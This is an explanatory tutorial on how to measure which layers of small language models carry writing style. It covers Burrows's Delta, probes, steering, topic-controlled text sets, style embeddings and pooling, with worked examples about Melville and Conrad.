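# Writing style inside small language models: which layers carry it and how to measure it

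## Style, layers and activations: the background

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers, then reworks that list in a series of steps called layers. The numbers reflect both the subject of the text and its style, meaning the writer's word choice, punctuation, sentence form, figures of speech and stance. Researchers can look for the part that reflects style, measure it and alter it. Small models, which here means transformers (the standard design for language models) with up to about 4 billion parameters, are convenient for this work because one graphics card can run them.

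Take two short accounts of the same event.

> The river rose in the night. By six the bridge was gone. Nobody was on it.

> It was some time before dawn that the river, which had been swelling since Tuesday, carried off the old bridge; and it is a mercy, I suppose, that no one happened to be crossing.

Suppose a model with 16 layers, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, processes each passage in turn. The layer at which its numbers separate the clipped passage from the winding one depends on what counts as style, which numbers we compare, and what "separate" means. It could mean that an outside observer could sort the passages from those numbers, or that the model's own predictions depend on the difference.

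### What counts as style

Style has several levels, and the two passages differ on all of them.

| Level | What it covers | Clipped passage | Winding passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | punctuation, length of words and sentences | 3 sentences, 16 words, no commas | 1 sentence, 34 words, 4 commas, a semicolon |
| Vocabulary | choice between near-synonyms, function words | "gone", "nobody" | "carried off", "no one", "a mercy" |
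| Syntax | types of sentence, order of clauses | simple sentences only | an "it was ... that" opening, a relative clause |
| Discourse | perspective, structure, figurative language, stance | no visible narrator | a narrator who comments as "I" |

Researchers divide style into levels differently. In *A Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Perspective for Understanding Style in Text*, Verma and Srinivasan (2019) use a semantic level in place of the table's discourse level, with pairs such as "He was not very often on time" and "He usually came late". *StyleChat* (2024), on generating dialogue in a given style, adds the density of figurative language. *DRAG* (2021), on rewriting text in an author's manner, mentions discourse structure, narrative style and tone but measures only surface, vocabulary and syntax. Studies often measure only these lower levels because they are easy to count. Some features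 of discourse can be counted too. In *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of student essays, 168 of the 355 style variables concern cohesion, for instance how many words neighbouring sentences share. But no one has a good way to count irony or a narrator's distance, and findings about "style" in a model usually concern only the first three rows of the table.

Voice is the combination of stylistic habits that makes one author's texts recognisable across topics. A combination is needed because different authors can share a single habit. Verma and Srinivasan measured ten books by each of five authors. Oscar Wilde and Rudyard Kipling had similar sentence lengths, at 20.4 and 19.3 words, but Kipling chose concrete over abstract words 61% of the time, compared with 42% for Wilde.

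The same figures show how easily topic and genre can affect a measurement of style. Abraham Lincoln had the most abstract vocabulary of the five, with words like "freedom", while Kipling's concrete words included "gongs" and "torch". Lincoln was writing about politics and Kipling was telling stories, so part of the gap comes from topic (what a text is about) and part from genre (the conventions that all speeches or all adventure stories share, whoever writes them). Style also differs from a chat persona, which is the character a chatbot presents, including its opinions and biography. A persona may have a style, but *StyleChat* also treats the two as separate. Researchers use the word "style" loosely enough that readers have to check what each paper means by it. *Style is NOT a single variable* (2019), for example, compares many kinds of style but leaves out both genre and the individual's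 writing style.

*CoCoNUTS* (2025), on detecting machine-written peer reviews, defines style as the features that one can change without fundamentally changing the core meaning. Verma and Srinivasan doubt that style can be separated from content in this way far beyond word choice and simple changes of syntax. They compare "A period of unfavorable weather set in" with "It rained every day for a week", which is plainer but also gives more information. The bridge passages also differ in content. Only the winding one mentions Tuesday and expresses relief, so a classifier could tell them apart by the word "Tuesday" alone.

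### Stylometry before neural networks

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. The classic case is *The Federalist*, 77 newspaper essays from 1787 and 1788 urging New York to ratify the American Constitution. Historians could not agree whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote 12 of them. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words per sentence and Madison 34.59.

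Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted words instead, mostly function words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which any topic requires. The word that best separated the two writers was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. They distrusted words like "war", whose rate ranged from zero to more than 14 per thousand depending on the essay's subject. In one of their two main analyses, they chose and weighted the words using about half of the papers of known authorship, then checked the result on the other half, because words chosen for working well on one set of texts tend to do worse on another. They concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed papers.

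In 2002 John Burrows proposed a general distance between texts on the same principle. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, write Burrows's Delta as

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|p_i(A)-p_i(B)|}{\sigma_i}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two texts, $n$ is the number of different words counted, $p_i(A)$ is the relative frequency of word $i$ in text $A$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that frequency over the whole corpus. The usual definition starts from z-scores, which also subtract the corpus mean from each frequency, but the means cancel when one compares two texts. Each word therefore contributes the gap between its two frequencies divided by $\sigma_i$. Suppose that the standard deviation is 1 per thousand for "upon" and 10 per thousand for "the". Then the gap of 2.8 between Hamilton and Madison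 on "upon" counts for 2.8, while a gap of 10 on "the" counts for only 1. Words whose rate hardly varies from text to text get the most weight. Supervised classifiers have since overtaken Delta at naming authors, but Pronin and Kazartsev still describe it as central to exploratory work.

Authorship attribution rests on the premise that writers have stable and largely unconscious habits. Craig points out in *Stylistic Analysis and Authorship Studies* that attribution researchers therefore avoid perceptible features where possible and use ones too low-level to imitate, whereas stylisticians look for patterns that affect readers. The same distinction applies to language models. A layer that separates Hamilton from Madison by their use of "upon" carries voice in the attribution sense, but perhaps nothing that a reader would notice.

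### From text to activations

Llama and GPT models are decoders, which means they process a text from left to right and predict what comes next. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The clipped passage has about 19 tokens, one for each word and each full stop. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B. Li (2022) explains in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* that the individual numbers in a word vector have no meaning of their own; the information lies in the vectors' positions relative to one another. A token's embedding is also the same in every context, so "bear" has the same one as a noun and as a verb.

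Context comes in through the layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. The model adds the output of each part to the vector it already had. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this to the token at position $t$:

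$$a_t^{(\ell)}=h_t^{(\ell-1)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\!\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right),\qquad h_t^{(\ell)}=a_t^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{FF}^{(\ell)}\!\left(a_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the activation of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_t^{(0)}$ is its embedding. Each layer adds to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of overwriting it, so what layer 2 contributes is still there at layer 12 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

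After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Information about style improves these predictions. For example, the sentence that follows "Nobody was on it." will probably be short too, and a model whose activations carry no information about the clipped style will predict it worse. Language models therefore learn some style without being trained on it specifically.

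Many studies use only the last token's activation, since only that one can contain information from the whole passage. In early layers it contains very little of it. Both bridge passages end with a full stop, so their last-token vectors are identical at the embedding stage. At layer 1, attention can mix in the earlier tokens, but each of those still represents an isolated word, so anything that depends on how words combine, such as the relative clause about Tuesday, needs further layers. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason their classifiers could not tell novels apart using the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B.

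It would be a mistake to conclude that early layers contain no style. Average the embeddings of all $T$ tokens instead, and the result is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t^{(0)}=\sum_{w}p_w\,e_w$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$ and $p_w$ its relative frequency in the passage. Those are the frequencies that Delta starts from, squeezed into 2,048 numbers. Much of what Mosteller and Wallace needed is therefore present before the first layer has run, and a last-token measurement misses it. The choice of how to turn many token activations into one vector for the text is called pooling, and it can move the apparent location of style by several layers.

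Some of the evidence on style comes from encoders, of which BERT is the best known. In an encoder, attention runs in both directions, so each token can draw on the text before and after it. The model is trained to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Encoders are good at producing vectors for comparison but poorly suited to writing text, which limits what we can learn from them about a model's output. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, averaged the token activations of ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 million parameters, and could recover features such as word length and punctuation density at every layer. Sarfati and colleagues used the last token of a decoder and tried to identify novels, which may explain why their results appear to conflict with these.

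In Li's experiments with RoBERTa, an encoder that succeeded BERT, grammatical errors were detectable in earlier layers than oddities of meaning. The levels of style might appear in a similar order, but this is only a hint because errors are not style.

### Probes, directions and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a model's activations, without changing the model. A linear probe computes $w\cdot h+b$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant. For the bridge passages, a positive result might mean "winding" and a negative one "clipped". Kulumba and colleagues probed for nine categories of feature. Their probes predicted mean word length best, explaining about 58% of its variance at the best layer.

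A style direction is a vector in activation space along which texts of one style differ from texts of another. For example, it could be the vector from the average activation of many clipped passages to the average of many winding ones. A single direction may not be enough to capture a style, but there is some evidence that it works for narrow attributes. Sarfati and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lyu and others, who found directions for formality and vocabulary complexity in a pretrained model. Sarfati and colleagues expect literary style, which mixes diction, syntax and narrative voice, to be harder.

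Probes and directions describe activations, while interventions change them during a run. The researcher then compares the output with that of an unchanged run. Steering adds a direction to the activations. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, for instance by putting the layer-6 activations from the winding passage into a run on the clipped one. Ablation removes a component or a direction to find out what the model loses without it.

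### Readable, used and steerable

These tools measure different things. If a probe on layer 3 sorts clipped passages from winding ones with 95% accuracy, style is readable at layer 3. To test whether the model uses the information the probe relied on, researchers can remove it and let the model continue a clipped passage. If its sentences grow longer, or its predictions change in some other way that bears on style, the model used that information. If nothing changes, the model did not use it, even if the probe was accurate. Researchers can also add a "winding" direction at layer 10 during the continuation. If semicolons and subordinate clauses start to appear, style is steerable at layer 10.

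Kulumba and colleagues have the clearest evidence that readable and used can come apart. They compared versions of ModernBERT that differed in how they scored two passages for common authorship. One version averaged the token vectors first; another compared the vectors token by token. Probes gave nearly the same results on both, and on an off-the-shelf encoder without any authorship training. Yet on a retrieval test the averaging version found 12% of the right passages among its top 20 and the token-by-token version 49%. The features were equally available and did not do equal work. (The probes covered countable features, so a difference in something subtler could have escaped them.)

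The same paper also reports patching each layer, and found that authorship information became decisive around layer 10 with averaging and layer 16 with token-by-token scoring. Those numbers deserve less weight because they depend on which activations were replaced, which the paper does not seem to describe fully. It describes patching as replacing one passage's activations at a layer with another's, then running the remaining layers. If that covered every token, the remaining layers would produce the other passage's result whichever layer was patched. The published curves start near or below chance, so the replacement was probably narrower than described.

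Steering is also an imperfect test of which layers a model uses for style. Adding a large enough vector at layer 10 can make a model write long sentences through a computation it never uses on ordinary text, so the effect doesn't show that the model normally uses that layer to control sentence length. Adding a single vector may also do nothing at a layer the output depends on, if the model spreads its information about sentence length over many directions or several layers.

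## Building a text set that separates style from topic

Probing, steering and patching all start from a set of labeled texts. A probe picks up whatever separates the labels, even just a word like "Tuesday" in the bridge passages. With 2,048 numbers per text, it can find almost any consistent difference.

### Choosing the label

The simplest label is a measured feature, such as commas per hundred words. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), which studies how well language models imitate individual bloggers, uses the rates of 60 common function words. If a probe predicts the comma rate well, it can read that one habit from the model, but this isn't evidence of voice. Counted features can also depend on content. A chapter full of dialogue has more question marks and uses "you" more often, whoever wrote it.

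A paired contrast consists of two versions of the same content, for example a formal and an informal complaint about a late train. If the content matches, the probe has to rely on formality or on something that accompanies it, such as longer words. The conclusion applies only to that contrast. Matching the content is the hard part. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) warn in *Causal-Steer* that when pairs match imperfectly, the difference between their activations mixes style with meaning. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who built pairs for 40 style features in *StyleDistance*, give sarcasm as an example of a feature that is hard to remove without changing the content.

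Author identity is the label most directly related to voice, but also the hardest to interpret. Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, distinguish three tasks. Attribution picks the author from a list of candidates. Verification asks whether one named candidate wrote a text. Same-authorship verification asks whether one person, possibly unknown, wrote both of two texts. A probe that attributes passages to five novelists could be distinguishing them by their subjects, since content alone can take an author classifier far above chance. Same-authorship verification on people who are absent from the training data is a stronger test, because the probe can't succeed by learning each author's favourite subjects. But two texts by one person often share a topic, so this test also needs controls for topic.

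### How a probe can score well without style

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much topic can contribute to a style model's score. They trained RoBERTa on Reddit comments to give similar vectors to comments by the same author and dissimilar vectors to comments by different authors. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model rates a random same-author pair as more similar than a random different-author pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model reached 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the collection and 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. The same-author pairs were identical in both tests. In more than half of them, both comments came from the same subreddit (one of Reddit's forums), compared with about 2% of the random different-author pairs, so a model could do well on the easier test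 by matching topics, such as cricket.

In fiction, a model can also tell authors apart by their characters' names. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, trained an authorship model on fan fiction, where about 35% of nouns are proper nouns, compared with 20 to 22% in Amazon reviews and Reddit comments. When they masked the proper nouns in the training texts, the model became better at finding other texts by the same author, on all three kinds of text. The unmasked model had probably relied on names and learned less about the writing habits that carry over to other texts. Genre can mislead in the same way, since a probe could separate Lincoln's speeches from Kipling's stories by detecting dialogue.

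Models represent the length of a text, so a probe can use it. When Wegmann and colleagues clustered comments by their vectors from the original RoBERTa, comments in one cluster averaged 15 characters and those in another averaged 1,278. Longer samples also make any author easier to recognise. In *PersonalBench* (2026), another study of imitated bloggers, the AUC for recognising authors rose from 0.76 with one post to 0.96 with five. Scores from studies with different excerpt lengths are therefore not comparable.

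Formatting is easy to overlook. In one of the clusters that Wegmann and colleagues found with their own trained model, 90% of the comments used a particular apostrophe character that almost no comments in other clusters used. The character may come from a Reddit user's phone or, in a digitised novel, from the publisher or whoever scanned the book.

A language model may have memorised passages from famous books. If *Pride and Prejudice* appeared many times in the training data, the model's activations may identify the book, and therefore its author, from memorised text rather than style. One warning sign is that the model can continue a passage word for word.

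Lastly, people may have written one class and a model the other. *PersonalBench* had Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers and scored the results with LUAR, a model meant to produce similar vectors for texts by the same author. The average similarity was 0.756 between two samples by the same blogger and 0.626 between samples by different bloggers. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against their targets, so they resembled the target's writing less than another blogger's did. If a researcher collects formal texts from people and has a model write the informal versions, a probe may separate the two by origin rather than by formality.

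### A procedure for building the set

1. Collect several works per author, on different subjects and if possible from different publishers, and cover the same genres for every author. Include some texts that the model is unlikely to have memorised, such as obscure works or ones that appeared after its training.

2. Match the negatives by topic. A negative is a text by another author that the probe has to tell apart from the target author's. Wegmann and colleagues took theirs from the same conversation, and the same idea works for scholarly passages on one topic. Matching by conversation still leaves some content. If one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors, whatever their style.

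3. For paired contrasts, write versions that hold the content fixed, and have the same model write both sides. Patel and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 100 pairs for each of their 40 features, then asked students whether each feature was present where it should be. The students agreed with the intended label 92% of the time. That doesn't show that nothing else changed, and rewrites that should vary only one aspect often vary others too.

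4. Mask names. Substituting names from one common list for all authors is probably safer than inserting a mask symbol, because a text full of mask symbols is unlike anything the model normally reads. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024), for instance, fine-tuned LUAR to adapt it to texts with masked topic words. Heavier masking removes more content but also some style. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues tried masking all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of the training text. Their models mostly lost little accuracy, which suggests that the remaining words carry a lot of information about the author. But a probe on such texts can't measure an author's choice between "gone" and "carried off".

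5. Cut every excerpt to the same number of tokens, and standardise apostrophes, dashes and line breaks unless those habits are what the study is about. Remove chapter titles and page headers.

6. Split by document. All excerpts from one book go into the training set or all go into the test set. Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *IDIOLEX*, base a model of style and dialect on the assumption that sentences are most alike within one document, then across documents by one author, then within one dialect. If that is right, a probe that trains and tests on different pages of the same book gets credit for recognising the book. For same-authorship verification, the authors in the two sets should differ as well.

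7. Run a word-counting baseline. *PersonalBench* compared LUAR with TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.54 on single posts and LUAR 0.76, so shared vocabulary explains little of LUAR's result there. If the baseline had matched LUAR, the texts would not have been fit for the purpose.

### Two authors, two books each

Herman Melville and Joseph Conrad each wrote about the sea and about life on land. Take Melville's *Moby-Dick* (sea) and *Pierre* (land), and Conrad's *Typhoon* (sea) and *The Secret Agent* (land). Suppose that at some layer the average activation of a book's excerpts is

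$$\mu=m\pm\alpha\pm\tau$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is a vector for the author (plus for Melville, minus for Conrad) and $\tau$ is a vector for the subject (plus for sea, minus for land). A simple probe scores each excerpt along the difference between the averages of the two training books. If the training books are *Moby-Dick* and *The Secret Agent*, that difference is $2(\alpha+\tau)$. The difference between the remaining books, *Pierre* and *Typhoon*, is $2(\alpha-\tau)$. How well the probe transfers depends on the product of the two:

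$$2(\alpha+\tau)\cdot 2(\alpha-\tau)=4\left(\|\alpha\|^2-\|\tau\|^2\right)$$

This is negative whenever subject has a larger effect than author, and the probe then gets most excerpts wrong. If both training books are about the sea, the training difference is $2\alpha$. The difference between the two land books is also $2\alpha$, so the product is $4\|\alpha\|^2$, which is positive whatever the effect of subject.

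In an invented example, the subject vector is perpendicular to the author vector and twice as long, and excerpts scatter around their book's average with a standard deviation equal to the length of $\alpha$. The same activations then give three very different results.

| Training books | Test excerpts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Moby-Dick* and *The Secret Agent* | new excerpts from the same two books | 99% |
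| *Moby-Dick* and *The Secret Agent* | *Pierre* and *Typhoon* | 9% |
| *Moby-Dick* and *Typhoon* | *Pierre* and *The Secret Agent* | 84% |

The 9% shows that the probe had mostly learned to tell sea from land, so a researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly report that the layer identifies authors almost perfectly. Only the 84% supports a claim about the authors, and two books each is still very few. The books also differ in other ways. For example, *Moby-Dick* is narrated in the first person, while the other three are mostly in the third person. There are four ways to choose one training book per author and test on the rest, and all four results are worth reporting. Cutting the books into more excerpts doesn't help much, because a claim about authors depends on the number of books.

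### When the style label is too narrow

The Melville and Conrad design works because each author appears with each subject. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, require more generally that any content be able to occur with any style. To meet this condition, they used short artificial reviews of food and drink, half positive and half negative, and treated sentiment as style. They trained a model to split each review's vector into a content part and a style part. Classifiers given the style part predicted sentiment every time but distinguished food from drink only 52% of the time, which is about chance.

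They then tried real news headlines, with much less success. They took 20,000 English headlines of 50 to 80 characters from general news sites and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write two variants of each. One kept the content and changed the style, and the other was supposed to do the reverse. For the second variant, they told the model to keep the same "grammatical skeleton" but use new nouns, verbs and adjectives, on the subject of universities. For example, "Queen Camilla is a mom of 2: What to know about her children" became "Professor Thompson is a mentor of 10: What to know about her students".

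Training rewarded the model for giving similar content vectors to headlines with the same content, giving similar style vectors to headlines with the same style, and reconstructing the original vector from the two parts. The model reconstructed the vectors well but did not separate style from content well, and the "style" vector mostly captured grammatical structure. When Wibisono and Wang combined the content of "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" with the style of a headline about Vietnam lifting travel restrictions, they got "Australia unleashes savagery on outdoor vegetarians".

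The prompt explains much of this failure. Headlines with the same skeleton usually have similar styles, but headlines with different skeletons can also share a style, and the model had no examples of that. Because each same-style variant had to replace the original's nouns, verbs and adjectives, the pairs also gave the model little reason to treat word choice as style. The evidence is a handful of sample rewrites with no accuracy figure, but the samples are bad enough to be convincing. Anyone who builds paired texts with a language model runs the same risk, because a probe trained on those texts will learn the prompt's definition of style.

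### Style embeddings and their limits

Researchers often want a measure of style that doesn't depend on the model they are studying. The usual choice is a style embedding, a vector from a separate model trained to place texts by the same author or in the same style close together. Training typically uses triplets. Patel and colleagues minimise

$$\max\left(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2+\lambda\right)$$

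where $f$ is the embedding model, $a$ is an anchor text, $p$ is a text that should be close to it, $n$ is one that should be far away, and $\lambda$ is a margin. The loss is zero once $n$ is farther from the anchor than $p$ by at least the margin. What the embedding captures depends on how one chooses $p$ and $n$.

LUAR (Rivera-Soto and colleagues, 2021) learns from authorship alone. It is trained to place texts by the same Reddit user close together and texts by different users far apart. Wegmann and colleagues also use authorship but take $n$ from the same conversation as the anchor. Patel and colleagues train their embedding, StyleDistance, on Wegmann and colleagues' data plus their own synthetic pairs. In the synthetic data for active voice, $a$ and $p$ are active sentences on different topics, and $n$ is a passive paraphrase of one of them.

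Wegmann and colleagues devised a task called STEL-or-Content to test whether an embedding depends on content. For example, the embedding has to place an informal anchor sentence closer to an informal sentence about something else than to a formal paraphrase of the anchor. This is hard because the paraphrase shares most of its words with the anchor. Patel and colleagues ran the task on five features and found average accuracies of 0.03 for LUAR, 0.22 for Wegmann's embedding and 0.29 for StyleDistance. Guessing would give 0.5, so content outweighed style most of the time in all three. StyleDistance scored 0.72 on formality but 0.25 or less on each of the other four features, including contractions and emoji. Wegmann and colleagues reported 0.42 for their own best approach, but 815 of their 1,830 questions were about formality.

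LUAR's 0.03 doesn't mean that it ignores style. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues used a model of the same design to search for Reddit texts by the author of a given sample. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the first correct text is top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Paraphrasing the sample by machine cut the model's score from 0.263 to 0.026, while the score of an embedding designed for meaning fell only from 0.043 to 0.026. Part of the larger drop may come from comparing machine-written samples with human texts, but the authorship model was clearly using more than content. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) found that distances between authors in a fine-tuned LUAR correlated fairly highly with their distances in both style and topic, and more highly with style.

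Training style embeddings to be independent of content helps, but they still carry some content. On the food and drink reviews, Wibisono and Wang could predict whether a review was about food or drink with 97% accuracy from StyleDistance and 96% from Wegmann's embedding. Topic can therefore be recovered from these vectors, at least for very short sentences. This test doesn't measure how much topic affects the distances between vectors, which are what most studies use.

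IDIOLEX is a newer attempt, for Arabic and Spanish only. It combines all layers of an encoder using learned weights, and trains on the closeness of sources (same comment, same author, same dialect) and a list of linguistic features. Its similarity scores correlate only weakly with similarity of meaning, at 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic, but a low correlation is easy to get because most random pairs of sentences have little meaning in common. A better test used Arabic sentences with the same meaning in different dialects, and the scores still separated nearby dialects from distant ones.

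An embedding that recognises authors well may still be sensitive to topic. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared how well six embedding models, including LUAR and Wegmann's, separate same-author from different-author pairs, and favoured a version of LUAR. In *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025), LUAR also beat a set of interpretable grammatical features. LUAR's advantage could come from detecting subtler style or from using topic, and we can't tell which from the AUC alone.

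These embeddings can also give misleading scores to a model's output. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, found that prompting a model to imitate an example gave high style scores because the model copied the example's wording. A rival system, TinyStyler, made short texts 2.3 to 4.4 times longer, which gave the embeddings more to match. It had also learned from embeddings trained with the same kind of objective as one of the three used to score it. A higher score is more credible if embeddings with different training also show it, counted features such as function-word rates move the same way, and the outputs are as long as the originals and don't reuse the example's phrases.

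## Fitting and checking a probe at every layer

Researchers find the layers where a style is readable by fitting a separate probe at each layer and comparing how well the probes label new texts. Fitting the probes is quick, but it is harder to tell whether one layer is really better than another, and whether a probe detects anything that word counts would miss.

### Recording the activations

Each excerpt goes through the model once, and the researcher saves the activations at the embedding and after every layer. Llama 3.2 1B gives 17 recorded levels, numbered 0 for the embedding and 1 to 16 for the layers. With 2,000 excerpts, one vector of 2,048 numbers per excerpt and level, and 4 bytes (32 bits) per number, the file takes up

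$$2{,}000\times 17\times 2{,}048\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 279\ \text{MB}$$

Saving the activations for every token of 300-token excerpts would take about 84 GB, so it is easier to pool first and save two or three pooled versions.

Some papers and programs call the first layer 0 and others call it 1, so a direction from "layer 10" can easily be applied at the wrong layer in a later experiment. The last level can also differ from the others, because some software applies the model's final normalisation (a rescaling of each vector) before returning it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, encountered this with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and therefore 29 levels. Probes for whether the model was about to refuse a question were equally accurate with and without the normalisation. But when Kazei added the probe's direction to the model's activations,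 the direction from the unnormalised version had only half the effect. This kind of mix-up may therefore affect steering without changing the probe's accuracy.

Models with different numbers of layers can be compared by relative depth. Layer 8 of 16 and layer 14 of 28 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### Pooling the tokens

The two usual choices are the last token's activation and the mean over all tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that scores every token and averages the scores. Once a linear probe has been fitted, this is the same as scoring the mean:

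$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w\cdot h_t+b\right)=w\cdot\bar h+b$$

The two still differ in training, because fitting $w$ to single tokens gives a different result from fitting it to means. Attention pooling also learns how much weight to give each token.

Learned weights need more data than a fixed rule such as using only the last token. On a task called *Truth*, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that learned weights over the last few positions beat the last token with 10,000 labels, but the last token did best with 100. For a style set of one or two thousand excerpts, a fixed rule is the safer starting point.

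Many decoders put a special marker before the text. Nothing comes before the marker, so its activation is the same for every excerpt, and it is often very large. In a mean over $T$ tokens, it contributes a fixed vector divided by $T$, which gives the probe information about the excerpt's length. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the marker out of the mean.

### Standardising and fitting

The 2,048 numbers in an activation have very different ranges, so the next step is to put them on one scale. For each number $j$ at each level, the researcher computes

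$$z_j=\frac{h_j-m_j}{s_j}$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that number over the training excerpts. Many studies then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 2,048 numbers with a few combinations of them that vary most from text to text. Kazei kept 16 and checked that the results did not depend on this by trying between 4 and 64. PCA carries a risk for style, because topic may account for most of the variation, and a subtle habit may be among the components that PCA throws away. It is worth running the probe without PCA as well.

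Both steps must use only the training documents. If the means or components also come from the test documents, the probe is fitted using some information about the texts it will be scored on.

For classes such as "Melville" and "Conrad", the probe is a logistic regression. Code the two classes as $y_i=+1$ and $y_i=-1$. The fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

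The first term is large when the probe puts an excerpt confidently on the wrong side. For a measured feature, such as commas per hundred words, $y_i$ is the measured value and the probe is a ridge regression, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-w\cdot z_i-b\right)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

In both formulas, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because the probe has more weights than training examples. Suppose we train on 1,400 of the 2,000 excerpts. A linear probe on 2,048 numbers can almost always separate 1,400 points perfectly, even if their labels come from coin flips, so high accuracy on the training excerpts is not evidence that a layer carries style.

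To choose $\lambda$, researchers hold out some of the training documents, test several values on them, and keep the best. They should repeat this at every layer, because a value that suits layer 3 may be too weak at layer 12 and cause a dip unrelated to style.

### Scoring the probe

Accuracy is the share of test excerpts that the probe puts in the right class. If 80% of the excerpts are by Melville, a probe that always predicts "Melville" has an accuracy of 80%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is 50%.

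AUC here is the chance that a random Melville excerpt scores higher than a random Conrad excerpt, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Scores on new books often all shift in one direction, for example because the books are set on land. If every score is too high, the probe may classify every excerpt as Melville, giving a balanced accuracy of 50% even though its AUC is 1. Reporting both measures reveals such shifts.

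For measured features the usual score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean of the true values. Say four test excerpts have 2, 4, 6 and 8 commas per hundred words and the probe predicts 3, 4, 7 and 6. The squared errors add up to 6 and the squared distances from the mean to 20, so $R^2$ is 0.7. Predicting the mean every time gives 0. On held-out texts $R^2$ can be negative, which means that the probe did worse than the mean.

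### How pooling shapes the depth curve

If a label depends mostly on vocabulary, the mean-pooled curve starts high and may peak early, because the mean at level 0 already reflects word frequencies. The last-token curve starts low and tends to peak later.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, found this pattern across 25 models and 13 datasets. With mean pooling, the best layer was early in 61.1% of runs. With the CLS token, a special token whose activation serves as an encoder's summary of the text, it was late in 66.8%. Most of this evidence concerns encoders, because they tested the decoders only on multiple-choice questions.

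Results from two studies of large and mid-size decoders conflict on whether mean or last-token pooling is better. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B for whether a question on Twitter or Reddit was rhetorical. A simple probe based on the difference between class averages reached an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65 in the early layers with either pooling. In deeper layers, the AUC rose to about 0.8 with the last token but stayed lower with the mean. The researchers suggest that averaging makes context available early, but later dilutes the signal with tokens that reveal little about whether the question is rhetorical.

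*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of text in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A hierarchical rule had the highest mean AUC, 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger on properties of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. Plain averaging was among the better rules and gave more consistent results across the three models than the last token did. Text length may explain part of the disagreement, because a single token probably summarises a short text better than a long one. Yao and colleagues' texts averaged 39 and 59 tokens, whereas most of Agarwal's had 300 to 500.

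*PoolBench* also shows how much the choice of negatives matters. Academic and bureaucratic tone were among the easiest properties to detect, with an AUC above 0.90 for every competitive rule. But their negatives came from different sources than the positives, so the probe could have recognised the source or its subject instead of the tone. For hedging, contrast and three other properties, Agarwal made the negatives by removing or replacing the relevant words in the same passage, and the probes scored close to chance. The two tests were not equally strict, so we can't conclude that tone is easier to read than hedging.

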